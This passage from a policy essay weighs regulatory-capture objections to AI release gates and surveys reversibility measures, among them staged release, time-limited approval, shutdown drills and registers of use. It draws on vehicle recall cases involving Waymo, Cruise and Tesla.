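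Axios reported in December that David Sacks, the White House adviser, had called the plan "regulatory capture". He meant that the companies would be writing rules to suit themselves. In September he had described the alarm about AI as a political ploy by the biggest companies (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same suspicion that the companies want to block new competitors. Sacks told CBS that developers should make sure their own technology is safe (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

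It is reasonable to suspect regulatory capture when a large AI company proposes testing rules. A testing programme that costs $10 million is a minor expense for Anthropic or OpenAI, but it could stop a start-up from launching anything. Large companies also employ many of the people who know how to design the tests. But the details of a proposal are better evidence of capture than who wrote it. A company seeking protection would probably want federal law to override stricter state laws and compliance to shield it from lawsuits.

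*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) approvingly quotes passages from Amodei's essay under which states could go further than federal law in most areas, and a company that followed the rules could still be liable for carelessness. In June, Anthropic had been more willing to let federal law override state law on the specific safety matters the federal law covered. The waiting period would affect whichever company was ahead the most.

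The charge fits an earlier OpenAI proposal better. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the proposal described the override of state law in far more detail than the tests, thresholds or assessing institutions. Most of what the system needed to work did not exist yet. If Congress passed such a law, companies could be protected years before the public was.

Sacks would instead leave safety to developers, but that would depend on every company making the choice OpenAI made about Astra 6.1. Jackson argues that competitors may not, because companies that are behind have the most to gain from releasing a risky model.

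Another objection is that officials shouldn't act before anyone has shown harm. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Act First, Learn Later* raises it against competition agencies, several of which ordered Meta in 2026 to open WhatsApp to other companies' chatbots before finishing their investigations. It argues that such orders "front-load the costs of being wrong". The same is true of a gate, which delays every good system to catch the bad ones. The objection has some force for a hosted chatbot, but much less for published weights, which no later order can retrieve. Laboratory tests can also show that a model is dangerous before it has hurt anyone, while harm to competition is harder to show in advance.

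A government could also misuse the power to block models, for example to retaliate against a company that criticized it. The California court found that the Trump administration had already retaliated against Anthropic by other means. Published criteria, written reasons, a deadline for each decision and a quick appeal would make such abuse harder. A deadline would also make delays less harmful, because companies could plan around it.

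Companies may respond to strict rules by releasing their products elsewhere. In June 2026 Apple said it would not launch new AI features for Siri in the EU with its next iPhone software, citing rules that require large platforms to work with competitors' products. In the same month OpenAI restricted the limited release of a new model to the United States, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026), two weeks after the American order against Fable 5. Withholding a hosted service from a country can protect people there, but they also lose its benefits. A country that blocks its own developers can still face the same danger from an open-weight model published abroad.

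### Between blocking and repairing

Regulators can also require measures that make a release easier to undo later. Each addresses a different cause of irreversibility.

| Measure | Cause it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | A system spreads faster than people can find its faults | Early users may be too few, or too careful, to reveal the harm |
| Time-limited approval | Regulators act too late | Refusing a renewal is painful once customers depend on the system |
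| Required fallback | The old software and staff disappear | Someone has to pay for capacity that is rarely used |
| Shutdown drills | Nobody knows what depends on the model | A short drill doesn't show what happens over months |
| Registers of use | Nobody knows where the model is | Entries go out of date, and private users stay off the list |
| Notice before publishing weights | Copies leave the developer's control | It does not bind developers abroad |

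In a staged release, a chatbot that gives one dangerous answer per 100,000 conversations might start with 50,000 users. If each user had ten conversations a day, the chatbot would give about five dangerous answers daily, which is enough for the developer to notice but few enough to investigate. A staged release works only if someone looks for these answers and the next stage depends on what they find. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations first, which limited misuse, but the company also learned less about how criminals would behave.

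OpenAI tried staged release with open weights in 2019. It published GPT-2, the model Kobie recalls it withholding as too dangerous, in four sizes between February and November. OpenAI said it had found no strong evidence of misuse before releasing the largest size, but by then two graduate students had already published their own copy of that size. Staged release therefore gains time only until someone else builds an equivalent model.

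Time-limited approval would make the company justify its system again. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances for medical AI that lapse unless the maker supplies confirmatory data. Permission could then end without the regulator having to discover the harm or start a case. The EU's AI Act already limits certificates for high-risk systems to four or five years, but many systems don't need an outside certificate. Four years is also long enough for an insurer to lose the staff who used to sort its claims. A first approval of six months or a year would be more useful, followed by longer ones if the system does well.

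Since January 2025 an EU regulation has required banks to plan how they would leave an outside technology supplier that supports a critical function. A similar rule could require a hospital to have a fallback, either a second AI model or enough trained staff to work without one. Keeping the staff costs more, but it also protects the hospital if every available model has the same fault.

Drills show whether the fallback works. The same EU regulation requires banks to test their continuity plans at least once a year. Netflix went further with Chaos Monkey, a program that switched off its servers at random during working hours so that engineers would build services that could keep running when a server failed. A benefits office could turn off its model for a day and see which payments stopped. An unannounced drill would be more realistic, but it would be reckless in an intensive care unit.

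Contractors needed weeks to find Claude in their own software, and a register can save that time. The Dutch government opened a public register of its algorithms in December 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal. To be useful in a recall, each entry should name the exact model and version, the supplier and someone who can switch the system off. The register should also cover models inside other companies' products, which an organisation may not know about unless its suppliers have to disclose them.

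Moonshot left about two weeks between offering Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API and its deadline for publishing the weights. A rule requiring notice before publication would make such a gap compulsory. A longer period, perhaps 60 days, would let outsiders test the model while its developer could still withdraw it. The notice period would be a gate if officials had the power to prevent publication. Even without that power, it would give software companies time to fix flaws that the model could exploit.

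### Why vehicle recalls can work

Modern cars show how well correction after release can work when these measures are in place. American manufacturers have to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about a safety defect within five working days of identifying it. Since 2021 they have also had to report many crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Registration records show who owns each car, and the manufacturer can often fix the car's software remotely. When a recall requires a visit to a garage, many owners never bring their cars in.

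In December 2023, two of Waymo's driverless taxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, minutes apart, because their software wrongly predicted how it would move while being towed. Waymo finished updating its whole fleet by January 12, before it filed the formal recall of 444 vehicles in February. Waymo operated the cars itself, so it didn't have to persuade owners to get the update.

Medical AI has no equally quick system. Lee and colleagues found that 59% of the recall events were still unresolved when their study ended, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years. Hosted models are more like Waymo's cars because one company can update them all, but regulators receive far fewer reports about their failures. Open-weight models have no known owners and no way to force an update.

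Compulsory reports work only if companies are honest. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, and later paid a $1.5 million penalty.

A remote update can also reach every car without solving the problem. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA had been investigating since August 2021 and had reviewed 956 crashes. Within days of the recall, Tesla began sending out an update that added warnings and stricter checks on drivers, so almost all of the delay came before the recall.

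By May 2024 NHTSA knew of 20 crashes in cars that had received the update, and it had opened a new investigation into whether the update was adequate. Owners had to opt in to part of the update, and drivers could easily reverse that part. The update may still have prevented other crashes. But drivers had come to trust Autopilot too much, and a software change would not necessarily change that.

Waymo has had a similar problem with school buses, which drivers must not pass while children are getting on or off. By late November 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo's cars since the start of the school year, five of them after the company said it had updated the software. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December. The district reported more violations afterwards, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation.
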